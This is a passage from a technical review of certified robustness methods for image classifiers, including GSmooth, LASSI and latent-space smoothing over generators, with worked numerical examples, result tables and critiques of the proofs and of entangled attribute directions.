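Over a change of total size ‖ξ‖, the winner's value of Φ⁻¹ can fall by at most M*‖ξ‖, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. The label stays the same until these two movements close the gap, so the certified radius is

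R = ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) / (2M*).

This is Corollary 1 of the GSmooth paper. If the mismatch is zero, M* equals 1/σ₁ and the formula reduces to the usual one for parameter noise. Without the augmented noise, a single random strength could move the hidden features only along one line, so the noise could not reproduce any movement away from that line. This is why M* grows without limit as σ₂ approaches zero.

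The corollary is a special case of Theorem 2, which allows other noise distributions and a nonlinear F₁. Its proof starts from the derivative of the average score with respect to ξ. The augmented noise makes it possible to exchange this for a derivative with respect to the noise. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from f to the noise density, so the result holds for any classifier. If h(p) is the fastest rate at which an average score of p can change as the noise moves, the radius becomes

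R = (1/(2M*)) ∫ dp/h(p), with p running from p_B to p_A.

In this version, the noise levels are part of h, and M* is the maximum of √(1 + ‖∂F₂/∂ξ − ∂F₁/∂θ‖²). For standard Gaussian noise, the integral equals Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). The proof takes M* outside an integral over θ, as if the mismatch were the same for every θ. This is true when F₁ is linear, so the corollary is better supported than the general theorem.

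When F₁ is linear, a more direct argument also works, though Hao and colleagues don't use it. The sum A₁θ + η is itself Gaussian, with covariance Σ = σ₁²A₁A₁ᵀ + σ₂²I, so GSmooth is ordinary smoothing of the hidden features with extra noise in the directions in which F₁ moves them. If Δ is the difference between the hidden features of τ̂(ξ, x) and those of x, the label is guaranteed not to change whenever √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) is less than half the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B).

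The direct comparison avoids a small difficulty in the original. The formula with M* starts from the surrogate's output at strength zero, but p_A is computed from the clean picture x. These match only if the surrogate returns x unchanged at strength zero, which a trained network will do only approximately. When they do match, √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) is at most M*‖ξ‖, so the direct comparison would certify at least as much as the original.

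### A worked example

Suppose σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.645, so half the gap between them is about 1.645.

With a Jacobian mismatch of 0.1, M* = √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24 and R ≈ 0.74. With a mismatch of 0.5, M* = √(4 + 25) ≈ 5.39 and R ≈ 0.31. A transformation with no mismatch would have a radius of 0.82.

The mismatch is a length over all the hidden features, so a mismatch of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 of them is about 0.009 per feature for each unit of strength. A small mismatch in every feature can therefore reduce the surrogate's radius by more than half.

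More parameter noise doesn't help much in such a case. With the mismatch at 0.5 and the same scores, even an unlimited σ₁ would raise R only to 0.33. Doubling σ₂ to 0.2 would raise R to 0.51 if the scores stayed the same, but in practice more noise in the hidden layer makes the pictures harder to classify, so p_A would fall.

### What the classifier needs to know

The smoothed classifier computes F₂ from the picture it receives, adds the two noises and averages the scores, without using x or ξ. The pictures passed to f have been transformed twice, once before the classifier received them and once during smoothing, and the theorem is about these pictures. GSmooth can therefore classify a blurred photograph without the sharp original, which the autoencoder requires.

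Calculating the radius requires the clean picture x. The bounds p_A and p_B come from it, and so does the mismatch, since the formula applies τ̂ to x. Researchers can report certified accuracy on a test set because they have the clean pictures, but a car's camera can't calculate the radius for the scene in front of it because it has no clean picture to use.

In principle, the argument also works from the blurred picture back to the clean one, because the limit on how fast the scores change is the same whether the blur increases or decreases. If M* were valid for every possible clean picture, the car could assume a maximum blur strength and check that the gap on the received picture exceeded 2M* times that strength. If it did, the received picture would have the same label as the unknown original. Hao and colleagues don't calculate such an M*.

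### Estimating M*

M* doesn't depend on f, but finding it means searching over all permitted strengths. For a transformation with few parameters, Hao and colleagues sample the range of ξ and take the largest value. They describe transformations with many parameters as a remaining challenge.

GSmooth also needs the norm of J − A₁ at each strength. To avoid calculating the whole matrix, it takes a unit vector u in the hidden layer and computes the gradient of ⟨F₂(τ̂(ξ, x)) − A₁ξ, u⟩ with respect to ξ, then adjusts u step by step to make this gradient as long as possible. Each step needs only one backward pass through the network.

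Both searches can underestimate M*, which makes the reported radius too large. The largest mismatch may lie between two sampled strengths, and gradient steps can stop before they reach it. Neither search can overestimate M*, because every mismatch it finds really occurs. In the worked example, a search that found a mismatch of 0.1 but missed one of 0.5 would give a radius of 0.74, while the formula allows only 0.31.

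For most of the transformations tested, the weak point is the sampling of ξ, not the search over u. A blur with a single strength, for example, has a Jacobian with one column, whose length can be computed exactly.

A missed maximum may matter less than this comparison suggests. The derivation adds up the displacement along the path from zero to ξ, so the average mismatch matters more than a brief peak. If the mismatch were 0.5 over one twentieth of the path and 0.1 elsewhere, the safe radius would still be about 0.69. But samples alone can't establish how high or wide an unseen peak is, so a radius based on them is still an unproven estimate.

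The grid of rotation angles in TSS, with 556 main angles on CIFAR-10 and 200 finer ones in each gap, could miss a maximum in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore add the finest spacing, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, to the changes measured on the grid. The Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast the measured change can grow. The total is a true upper bound because it also covers the angles between the samples. GSmooth could use a similar term if someone bounded how fast the mismatch changes with ξ. This would require bounding second derivatives of the surrogate, and Hao and colleagues describe no such step.

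### Certified accuracy

The main experiments cover CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the four transformations that had no earlier certificates, GSmooth reached these certified accuracies, in per cent:

| Transformation | Strength up to | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 10 | 95.9 | 39.7 | 27.2 |
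| Defocus blur | 5 | 89.2 | 25.0 | 13.1 |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 93.9 | 44.6 | 14.2 |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 87.1 | 45.3 | 30.2 |

Each transformation has its own scale of strength, so the rows don't show which one is hardest at an equal level of damage. The figures are reduced to account for the surrogate's error, based on the paper's Theorem 3. Any underestimate of M* would make them too high.

The method works well on MNIST, though handwritten digits are easy to recognise. On photographs, it gives a correct and certified label to fewer than half of the pictures. A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 picture the same label would have a certified accuracy of 10% at any strength. The 25.0% for defocus blur is better, but would be far too low for safety-critical use.

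Hao and colleagues list TSS and the other earlier methods as unable to certify any of these four transformations. That was true of the existing tools, but TSS could in principle be extended to them. Li and colleagues point out that their sampling method applies to any transformation whose pixel values change continuously with its parameters, apart from a finite number of jumps. The method needs a Lipschitz constant for each transformation, which someone has to derive by hand. GSmooth replaces that derivation with training, which is its main practical advantage.

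Hand-derived bounds, where they exist, give better results than GSmooth. On rotation, GSmooth certified 95.7% of MNIST pictures up to 50° and 65.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures up to 10°, compared with 97.4% and 70.6% for TSS. On CIFAR-100, GSmooth certified 33.2% and TSS 36.7%. For scaling by up to 30%, GSmooth reached 95.9%, 54.3% and 31.2% on the three datasets, and TSS reached 97.2%, 58.8% and 37.8%. Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to the more elaborate Lipschitz bound in TSS. The loss of 1 to 7 percentage points seems modest, given that GSmooth doesn't require deriving such a bound by hand.

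The two systems score about the same on most resolvable transformations. On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 82.2% of pictures against shifts and TSS certified 80.8%. For brightness and contrast changes, GSmooth certified 82.5% and TSS 82.4%. These results are weak evidence about the surrogate, since transformations that compose don't need one. TSS was also tested on only 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, so a difference of a percentage point or two is hard to interpret.

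### How much the proof loses

Certified accuracy can be low because the proof is too cautious or because the classifier really does fail. To find out which, Hao and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 classifiers by searching for the strengths that did the most harm. The search used gradients averaged over the classifier's random noise, so that the noise couldn't hide weaknesses. The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under attack, in per cent:

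| Transformation | Ordinary classifier, attacked | GSmooth, certified | GSmooth, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 3.4 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Shifts | 4.2 | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| Brightness | 9.6 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| Rotation | 65.4 | 65.6 | 68.4 |
| Rotational blur | 33.1 | 39.7 | 45.0 |
| Defocus blur | 16.6 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Pixelation | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.2 |

If the certificates are valid, GSmooth's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, which differ by at most 5.3 points. For defocus blur the difference is only half a point, so a better proof could raise this classifier's certified accuracy by no more than that. In the autoencoder experiment, by contrast, a certified accuracy of zero did not show how robust the classifier was.

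The attacks also provide a limited check on M*. A badly underestimated M* could have pushed certified accuracy above accuracy under attack, which didn't happen in any row, but smaller errors would go unnoticed. The paper compares only totals, and a stricter test would check whether an attack changed the prediction for any individual certified picture.

GSmooth's benefit over an ordinary classifier is very large for Gaussian blur and shifts, but only about 9 points for defocus blur and 11 for pixelation. For rotation up to 10°, the ordinary classifier does nearly as well, so the smoothing mainly adds the guarantee.

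One reason for the low accuracy on defocus blur may be the range of strengths. If a strength of 5 means a blur radius of 5 pixels, as it commonly does, each pixel becomes an average over a disc about a third as wide as a CIFAR-10 picture, which would leave few details. GSmooth classified 76.8% of images correctly on the defocus blur in the standard corruption benchmark, where the blur is not chosen to fool this classifier.

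On the same benchmark, GSmooth was more accurate than AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered copies of each picture and offers no certificates, on five of the six corruptions tested. The gap was largest on pixelation, where GSmooth scored 76.7% and AugMix 50.9%. AugMix was ahead on brightness, by 82.4% to 72.1%. GSmooth also beat TSS on all six corruptions, but never by more than 2 points.

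### Choosing the noise

Hao and colleagues varied both noise levels for rotational blur and found that the augmented noise, σ₂, affected certified accuracy much more than the parameter noise, σ₁. On CIFAR-10 with σ₁ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 46.5% at σ₂ = 0.05 and 48.4% at σ₂ = 0.10, then fell to 38.8% at 0.15 and 18.3% at 0.25. With σ₂ fixed at 0.10, it stayed between 45.5% and 48.4% as σ₁ went from 0.1 to 0.75. The pattern on CIFAR-100 was similar, and the best result was 27.2% at σ₁ = 0.25 and σ₂ = 0.10.

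Their explanation is that more noise lowers M* but also makes the pictures harder to classify. From the numbers, the second effect seems to be larger over most of the range. When the mismatch is large, reducing σ₂ from 0.10 to 0.05 nearly doubles M* but lowers accuracy by only 2 points. Most of the pictures that GSmooth could classify must therefore have had scores well above what the certificate required. This is consistent with the small differences between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. A surrogate with a lower mismatch might help mainly by allowing less augmented noise, which would make the pictures easier for the base classifier to classify.

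The range of strengths used in this experiment is unclear. The best CIFAR-100 result matches the one in the main experiments, which suggests the same range. But the best CIFAR-10 result is 48.4%, compared with 39.7% in the main experiments, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the range is the same, the 48.4% can't belong to the classifier in the attack table, because attacks reduced that classifier's accuracy to 45.0%.

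The paper also doesn't give the scale on which the surrogate measures strength, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know. It must differ from the scale used in the results. M* is at least 1/σ₁, so with σ₁ = 0.1, certifying a strength of 10 would need a Φ⁻¹(p_A) of about 100, which no feasible number of samples can establish.

For zoom blur, uniform noise was better on average for certifying small strengths and exponential noise for large ones, though this varied by dataset. Theorem 2 assumes a smooth density, but the uniform and exponential densities both have an abrupt edge. Li and colleagues derive separate radii for such noise when the transformations compose. The GSmooth paper doesn't adapt its proof in the same way.

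Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 degraded the pictures severely whether it was added to the pixels or to the hidden layer, but shapes were easier to recognise when it was added to the hidden layer. This may help the base classifier, although the pictures were compared only by eye.

### The missing snow

The GSmooth paper opens with snow as its example, but none of its certified results covers snow or any other weather. Even in their tests on the corruption benchmark, Hao and colleagues chose only deterministic corruptions, which always give the same result for the same picture and strength.

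The form of the surrogate probably explains this. H(F₁(ξ) + F₂(x)) produces exactly one picture for each strength, whereas snow of a given density can fall in countless patterns. A surrogate with a single severity number could at best learn one pattern or a blurred average of many. ξ would also have to describe where the flakes are to cover real snowfall, which could take hundreds of numbers. Sampling the range of ξ to find M* would then be infeasible, since even ten values for each of a hundred numbers make 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. An autoencoder can represent this variety more easily because its latent code can describe the pattern as well as the amount, but it has the clean-input requirement.

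### Tests and alternatives since 2022

Korzh and colleagues included GSmooth in their 2023 comparison of certification methods and tested only resolvable transformations. They measured 85.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.4% on CIFAR-100 for brightness and contrast together, close to the 82.5% and 42.3% in the original GSmooth paper by Hao and colleagues. They also measured 62% on ImageNet, which the original paper did not use.

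For Gaussian blur, however, Korzh and colleagues report a certified accuracy of zero for GSmooth on all three datasets, without giving a reason. The original figures were 67.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100. A score of exactly zero suggests that the noise level or the number of samples limited the certified radius, since even a weak classifier would usually certify a few pictures. This happened in TSS, where certified accuracy for blur on ImageNet was 51.6% with exponential noise of mean 10 but zero with a mean of 5. The zero is therefore weak evidence against GSmooth, but the original blur results remain unconfirmed.

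There seems to be no published replication of the results for rotational blur, defocus blur, zoom blur or pixelation, the transformations that require the surrogate. Korzh and colleagues describe a possible alternative. Their framework allows extra Gaussian noise on the pixels, which they note could in principle extend it to transformations that don't compose, for much the same reason that augmented noise works in GSmooth. They didn't test this, since they set the noise to zero in their experiments.

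*veriFIRE* (2026) uses a learned network to imitate an image transformation, as GSmooth does, but does not combine it with random noise. It places a blur network in front of a wildfire detector and formally verifies the two together. The blur network imitates the sensor manufacturer's own blur formula for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, using four numbers for the target's position, its brightness and the spread of the blur. As in GSmooth, the transformation was already computable, and the network puts it into a form that the proof method can handle. *veriFIRE* reports that the approximation error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise, though this is easier to achieve for 25 pixels than for a whole photograph.

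The radar classifier in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* has no certificate. It withstood attacks better than smoothing with pixel noise did for the same number of classifier evaluations, but it needed more computation. It was also more accurate than the unsmoothed classifier on unattacked images.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies classifiers against camera movement without a surrogate network, using an exact relation it derives between the camera's position and the pixel values. The method produced bounds up to 7% tighter than earlier work and ran up to 89% faster. It also exposed weaknesses in a classifier that recognises runways. Like the rotation bound in TSS, it relies on geometry that blur and weather don't have.

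## LASSI: smoothing along attribute directions in an invertible generator

GSmooth adds noise to a hidden layer because applying its surrogate network twice isn't the same as applying it once. A generator that can also run backwards, from picture to code, avoids this problem. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses such a generator in a system called LASSI, which certifies that a classification holds under changes to a person's appearance. LASSI's goal is *individual fairness*, which here means that two faces differing only in an attribute such as skin tone or age get the same classification.

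Smile detection is a simple example. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained a smile classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels per face. The classifier was right 89.3% of the time, but it wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of non-smiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3% of other non-smiling faces. When they used a generator to change a face's age or makeup, the classifier's answer sometimes flipped although the mouth looked almost the same. LASSI tries to prove that no such flip can happen for a given face.

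### A generator that runs backwards

LASSI uses the type of generator that Kingma and Dhariwal (2018) describe in *Glow*. It is built mainly from *coupling layers*. Each layer splits its input into two halves, leaves the second half unchanged, and uses it to calculate a scale and a shift for the first. If the halves are the single numbers 4 and 3, and a small network turns the 3 into a scale of 2 and a shift of 1, the output is 9 and 3. To invert the layer, one feeds the unchanged 3 to the same network, which gives the same scale and shift, and computes (9 − 1)/2 = 4. The network itself never has to be inverted, so it can be as complicated as its designers like. Between coupling layers, Glow mixes the channels with an invertible matrix, so every number eventually gets changed.

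Training adjusts the layers until the codes of real pictures look like draws from a Gaussian. No layer discards information, so the latent code has as many numbers as the picture, or 12,288 for a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. Each picture x has exactly one code z = g⁻¹(x), and g(z) returns x. A variational autoencoder finds the code only approximately, and an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Smoothing with generators that lack an exact inverse needs other methods.

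### Similar people as a line of codes

To find a direction for an attribute, Kingma and Dhariwal average the codes of pictures that have it, average the codes of pictures that don't, and subtract. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector a to the code of a face should then make that face paler or older, for example. LASSI defines the pictures similar to x as

S(x) = { g(z + t·a) : |t| ≤ T },

where t is the amount of change and T its largest permitted value. In the latent space this is a line segment with z in the middle.

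As a learned transformation, the edit is τ̂(t, x) = g(g⁻¹(x) + t·a). Applying it first with t and then with s gives

τ̂(s, τ̂(t, x)) = g( g⁻¹(g(z + t·a)) + s·a ) = g( z + (t + s)·a ) = τ̂(t + s, x).

The transformation is therefore resolvable, and its parameters add. This also means that the classifier does not need a clean input when the generator made the edit. The altered face encodes onto the same line as the original, so adding noise along a produces the same cloud of codes, shifted by t. Wong and Kolter's system has no such guarantee for a picture that is encoded and corrupted a second time.

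LASSI's noise is also much easier to handle than Wong and Kolter's. They added noise to 512 coordinates, which took nearly all the codes far outside the learned set. LASSI adds a single random number, θ ~ N(0, σ²), to t. If σ equals T, about 68% of the draws stay inside the permitted segment.

### Center smoothing

In LASSI, a second network, R, turns the code into a shorter vector called the *representation*, which a classifier then takes as input. The two networks are separate so that one organisation can prepare fair representations for others to use in their own tasks. The certificate must therefore first bound how far the representation can move as t changes.

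A majority vote doesn't work for representations, because they are lists of numbers and two random draws will hardly ever agree exactly. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) replace the vote with a different procedure in *Center Smoothing*. Applied to LASSI, it computes R(z + θ·a) for many random θ, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the results, and returns its centre. A few outliers have no effect on this centre, though they could shift an average a long way.

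To see why the centre is stable, suppose that a ball of radius r around the centre c contains more than half of the results, and still does after any shift of t up to T. Let c′ be the centre that the procedure returns after such a shift. It is the centre of the smallest ball containing half of the new results, and this ball has radius at most r because the ball around c also contains half of them. Since one ball contains half of the new results and the other contains more than half, they must share a point. That point is within r of both centres, so the centres are at most 2r apart.

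Cohen and colleagues' formula determines how large r must be. For the ball to contain more than half of the results after a shift of T, it must contain more than a fraction Φ(T/σ) of them before the shift, which is 84% when T equals σ.

Working from samples makes the requirement stricter. Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled result with the lowest median distance to the others. Any two points in the best ball are at most two of its radii apart, so the ball around the chosen point is at most twice as large as the best one. The bound on the movement of the centre then rises from 2r to 3r, and LASSI uses

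d_cs = 3r.

Better approximations exist for ordinary straight-line distance and would bring the factor closer to 2. A looser notion of distance can make the factor much larger. It was 10 when Kumar and Goldstein used a squared distance between features to measure how different two generated pictures look.

Kumar and Goldstein also add a safety margin, usually 0.05, which raises the share of results the ball must contain from 84% to 87.0%. With 10,000 samples and an error probability of 0.005, allowing for sampling error raises it to 88.6%. If T were twice σ, the ball would have to contain 99.95% of the results, and the five or so most extreme ones would determine the radius.

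### The two-part certificate

Ordinary randomized smoothing takes care of the final classifier. With noise of standard deviation σ_rs on the representation, the certified radius is

d_rs = σ_rs Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Every similar face has a smoothed representation within d_cs of c, so they all get the same label if

d_cs < d_rs.

If the two sampling procedures fail with probabilities of at most α_cs and α_rs, the combined confidence is at least 1 − α_cs − α_rs.

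In an example with invented numbers, let T and σ both be 1, and suppose that 88.6% of the sampled representations lie within 0.20 of the centre. Then d_cs is 0.60. If σ_rs is 0.5 and the winning label has a probability of at least 0.95, d_rs is 0.5 × 1.645, or about 0.82. This is larger than d_cs, so the face passes. With α_cs = 0.01 and α_rs = 0.001, the confidence is 98.9%.

If the radius of the ball were 0.30 instead of 0.20, d_cs would be 0.90 and the certificate would fail, unless the winning label's probability rose above 0.964. This failure wouldn't mean that the classifier treats anyone unfairly, because the condition compares only lengths, not directions. The representation might be moving parallel to the boundary between the two labels, so that it could move any distance without crossing it.

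Smoothing the whole system with noise on t alone would avoid this loss. A single vote with σ = 1 would need only a p_A above 0.84 to cover the same range. However, the whole system would then need a new certificate for every new classifier. With LASSI, the party that prepares the representation calculates d_cs once for each face, and anyone who trains a classifier on it only has to calculate d_rs.

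The confidence level 1 − α_cs is best read as applying to a comparison with any one altered face, though Kumar and Goldstein's theorem is worded as if it covered all of them together. In their proof, the centre computed from the altered picture is itself an estimate, and it can fail each time it is computed. The procedure can also abstain on one of two similar faces and answer on the other, so an applicant whose photograph the system refuses to process is treated differently too.

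### Training and results

A network trained only to classify has no reason to keep similar faces close together. Peychev and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the classification loss, equal in essence to

max over |t| ≤ T of ‖ R(z) − R(z + t·a) ‖,

which is the furthest that the representation moves along the segment. Training searches for a bad value of t and then adjusts R to reduce the movement there. R can't satisfy the penalty just by shrinking every representation, because the classifier's noise would then swamp the differences between smiling and unsmiling faces.

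The LASSI experiments used CelebA, with smile detection among the tasks, and FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race. Further experiments used larger images (128 by 128 pixels) and transferred the representations to new tasks. The main measure was the share of test faces that satisfy d_cs < d_rs. Unlike certified accuracy, this share includes misclassified faces, so it needs to be read alongside ordinary accuracy.

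According to Peychev and colleagues, LASSI raised certified fairness by up to 90% without a significant loss of accuracy.

Some of this gain may come from making the classifier's existing behaviour easier to prove, rather than from changing how it treats people. The true share of fairly treated faces can exceed the certified share, but not the share of faces that get the same answer at both ends of the segment. It may be lower than the latter, because a label could change partway along and change back.

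The small loss in accuracy makes sense because R only has to be constant along one direction out of 12,288, and most of the evidence for a smile lies in the others. The same reasoning suggests that the certificate is meaningful only to the extent that this one direction is.

Peychev and colleagues also tried other ways of computing a. One, from Denton and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to separate codes with the attribute from codes without it, and uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Vectors from different methods can differ in length, so the same range of t can change the image a lot with one vector and barely visibly with another. A high certified rate therefore indicates a fair classifier only if someone has checked the images at both ends of the segment.

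### Limits of exact inversion

In Wong and Kolter's terms, an invertible generator has zero fidelity error for any picture, even one unlike its training data, if the whole latent space may be used. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019) reports that a Glow model trained on CelebA faces could represent a car, a house door and butterfly wings, though it assigned them very low likelihoods, which caused instability.

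Computers also round numbers, and coupling layers can magnify the rounding errors. If ten layers each multiply a value by 0.1, running them backwards multiplies any error by ten billion. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. It reconstructed CIFAR-10 pictures almost perfectly, but the error was infinite for 37.0% of pictures from a texture dataset and 24.9% from a dataset of places. They also found an input that a Glow model trained on CelebA could not reconstruct, even though the input was within rounding distance of a training picture. Layers that only add a shift were more stable, as were layers that kept the scale between 0.5 and 1.

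This matters for LASSI because its proof assumes that an altered face encodes to exactly z + t·a. Even with a numerically stable generator, ordinary image files break this assumption slightly because they round each colour value to one of 256 levels. The rounded image's code lies slightly off the line, and the certificate covers only movement along a. Rotation has a similar problem with the pixel grid, which Fischer and colleagues solved by bounding the rounding error. A small margin between d_cs and d_rs might be enough to cover the effect in practice, but proving this would require a bound on how much rounding can change the outputs of the encoder and R.

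A larger gap remains even with perfect arithmetic. Two photographs of the same person that differ only in skin tone both have exact codes, but nothing guarantees that the second code lies on or near the line through the first in direction a. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how well the generator and the attribute vector capture the intended change.

### Entangled attributes

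An attribute direction is *entangled* if moving along it also changes other attributes. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) gives the example of an edit meant to make somebody older that also adds glasses. The survey traces entanglement to real biological connections between attributes and to biases in the training data, and calls it an open challenge.

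Denton and colleagues found that their makeup direction sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair, even though they had balanced the training examples by gender to prevent this. They warn against reading causes into such edits, because a latent space reflects only which features tend to occur together. Their generator was a GAN, but the averages that LASSI uses come from the same collection of faces and would contain the same correlations.

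Entanglement can make a certificate miss the very unfairness it is supposed to exclude. Suppose, as a simplified case, that one coordinate of the code controls skin tone and another controls the beard, and that the estimated skin-tone direction is a = (1, 0.5). A classifier with the score

skin tone − 2 × beard

is perfectly constant along a, since a full step changes the score by 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. It passes for every face and every T. Yet two people who differ by one unit of skin tone and in nothing else get scores a full unit apart. The penalty in LASSI's training would do nothing to discourage such a classifier.

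The opposite mistake, using a direction that also changes the attribute being classified, reduces accuracy. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) found a weak negative correlation between the CelebA directions for smiling and pale skin, in a different kind of generator. If LASSI's pale-skin direction also weakened the smile a little, the certificate would require the same label for faces whose correct labels might differ. The small loss of accuracy suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for smile detection.

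A common remedy is to subtract the unwanted part of a direction. If b is the unit vector for the beard direction, the corrected direction is a − (a·b)b. In the example, b = (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which changes only skin tone. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) used this method to separate eyeglasses from age and gender, which were strongly correlated in both real and generated faces. GCERT, a later verification system, also relies on orthogonal directions.

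But b is estimated from the same data as a, so it may be entangled too. If the estimated beard direction were (0.45, 0.89), the correction would give about (0.6, −0.3), which changes skin tone and removes some of the beard. The two directions would be orthogonal but still entangled. *SC2GAN* (2023) reports that separate directions were still hard to learn when attributes were strongly correlated. Earlier methods often avoided this problem by limiting which layers of the generator an edit could change. For instance, an edit that adds lipstick can leave the early layers, which control the overall look of the face, unchanged.

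Checking a direction properly requires pairs of pictures that differ in only one attribute. Peychev and colleagues ran such a test on 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-drawn objects whose colour, size and other properties vary independently, so the true altered version of each picture is available. No such pairs are available for faces. Denton and colleagues propose asking people what they see change along a direction. This would catch unintended changes, such as an added beard, but only in the pictures people are shown.

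Later work on individual fairness in latent spaces seems to have turned more towards testing than proof. *Latent Imitator* (2023) approximates a classifier's decision boundary by a flat surface in a GAN's latent space, moves random codes to that surface, and tests a candidate on each side. It found more natural-looking cases of discrimination than six earlier methods, and did so faster. Retraining on these cases made the classifiers fairer but did not certify their fairness.

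## Smoothing in the latent space of pretrained image generators

LASSI depends on a generator that can turn any picture into its exact latent code. Most image generators, including the widely used generative adversarial networks StyleGAN and BigGAN, only turn codes into pictures. Adding smoothing noise to the code still works with them, as it did in Wong and Kolter's system, but the certificates then cover pictures the generator has made and do not automatically extend to photographs.

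### Five directions for faces

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, smoothed three face-recognition networks over StyleGAN codes. They took five directions from InterFaceGAN, for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, and looked at generated faces to judge how far a code could move in each direction before the face seemed to belong to another person. They added noise only along these directions, so it has five coordinates instead of StyleGAN's 512 and a typical length of about 2.2σ. This is less than the 3.2σ that can be certified with 10,000 samples, which avoids the overshoot in Wong and Kolter's experiment.

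Certified accuracy within the permitted changes was very low, yet when Pérez and colleagues attacked the unsmoothed networks within the same limits, the networks still recognised 71.0% to 84.9% of the faces. A missing certificate only means that the proof failed, so their conclusion that stronger attacks would succeed doesn't follow from the certificates. Their use of off-the-shelf networks, without training them on noisy codes, may explain much of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

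### A generator with named concepts

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses latent smoothing to compare standard classifiers, which predict a label directly from the image, with *concept bottleneck models*. These first predict named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to predict the label. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the extra step makes a classifier more robust.

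The comparison uses two datasets. CUB-200-2011 has photographs of 200 bird species, and RIVAL-10 has ten broader classes, such as trucks and birds. StyleGAN generates the CUB-200-2011 images, and BigGAN generates the RIVAL-10 images. Both generators are frozen, meaning their weights stay fixed during the experiments.

To make attributes adjustable, Zhang and colleagues insert a small autoencoder from Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, between the generator's first part, g₁, and its second, g₂. The encoder E turns the output of g₁ into a list of concepts, and the decoder D turns the list back into something g₂ can use:

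g(z) = g₂( D( E( g₁(z) ) ) ).

Each concept is a pair of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". Swapping the two flips the concept, and g₂ then generates the altered image. There are 15 concepts for CUB and 18 for RIVAL-10.

Both classifiers are built on ResNet-50 networks. Zhang and colleagues test them only on generated pictures that both label the same way, and treat that label as correct. Some rule like this is necessary because the species of a generated bird is uncertain. But "smoothed accuracy" then measures only whether smoothing preserves the shared label, which may itself be wrong. The rule also excludes pictures on which the classifiers disagree, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

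### Gaussian noise on the latent code

The first certificate is the usual one for smoothing, with noise from N(0, σ²I) on z. Its radius R is an ℓ2 radius, meaning an ordinary straight-line length, in the latent space. Each certificate uses 1,000 samples and has a stated confidence of 95%. The results for CUB, averaged over five random sets of 200 pictures, were:

| Noise level σ | Standard, smoothed accuracy (%) | Standard, average radius | Bottleneck, smoothed accuracy (%) | Bottleneck, average radius |
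|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2 | 0.023 | 97.4 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4 | 0.075 | 84.9 | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7 | 0.103 | 77.2 | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4 | 0.126 | 57.1 | 0.118 |

The standard classifier does better at every noise level except the lowest, where the bottleneck model has slightly higher accuracy. The average radius excludes pictures whose label changed or on which the procedure abstained. If those pictures are counted as zero, the standard classifier's average is about 0.084 at σ = 0.10 and 0.079 at σ = 0.30, so the larger noise no longer looks better.

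These radii are small. A typical code of 512 numbers has a length of about 22.6, so a radius of 0.10 is less than half a per cent of that length.

On RIVAL-10, both classifiers kept every label at every noise level, and their radii were almost identical. At σ = 0.10 the average was 0.246, or 2.46σ, which is the most that 1,000 unanimous samples can certify at α = 0.001. (Zhang and colleagues state a confidence level that would allow 2.51σ, so this result seems to come from a stricter setting.) The experiment therefore gives a lower bound on both radii but can't show which classifier is more robust.

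Zhang and colleagues also measured how often random changes to the code altered the unsmoothed classifiers' answers. They describe the size of these changes, ε, as a length, but it seems to be the noise level for each coordinate. The standard classifier changed its answer on 42.2% of the bird pictures at ε = 0.1, close to the 39.2% in a separate test with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.10. With 512 coordinates, such noise has a length of about 2.3, over twenty times the average certified radius, so these results describe much larger changes than the certificates do.

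### Random flips of concepts

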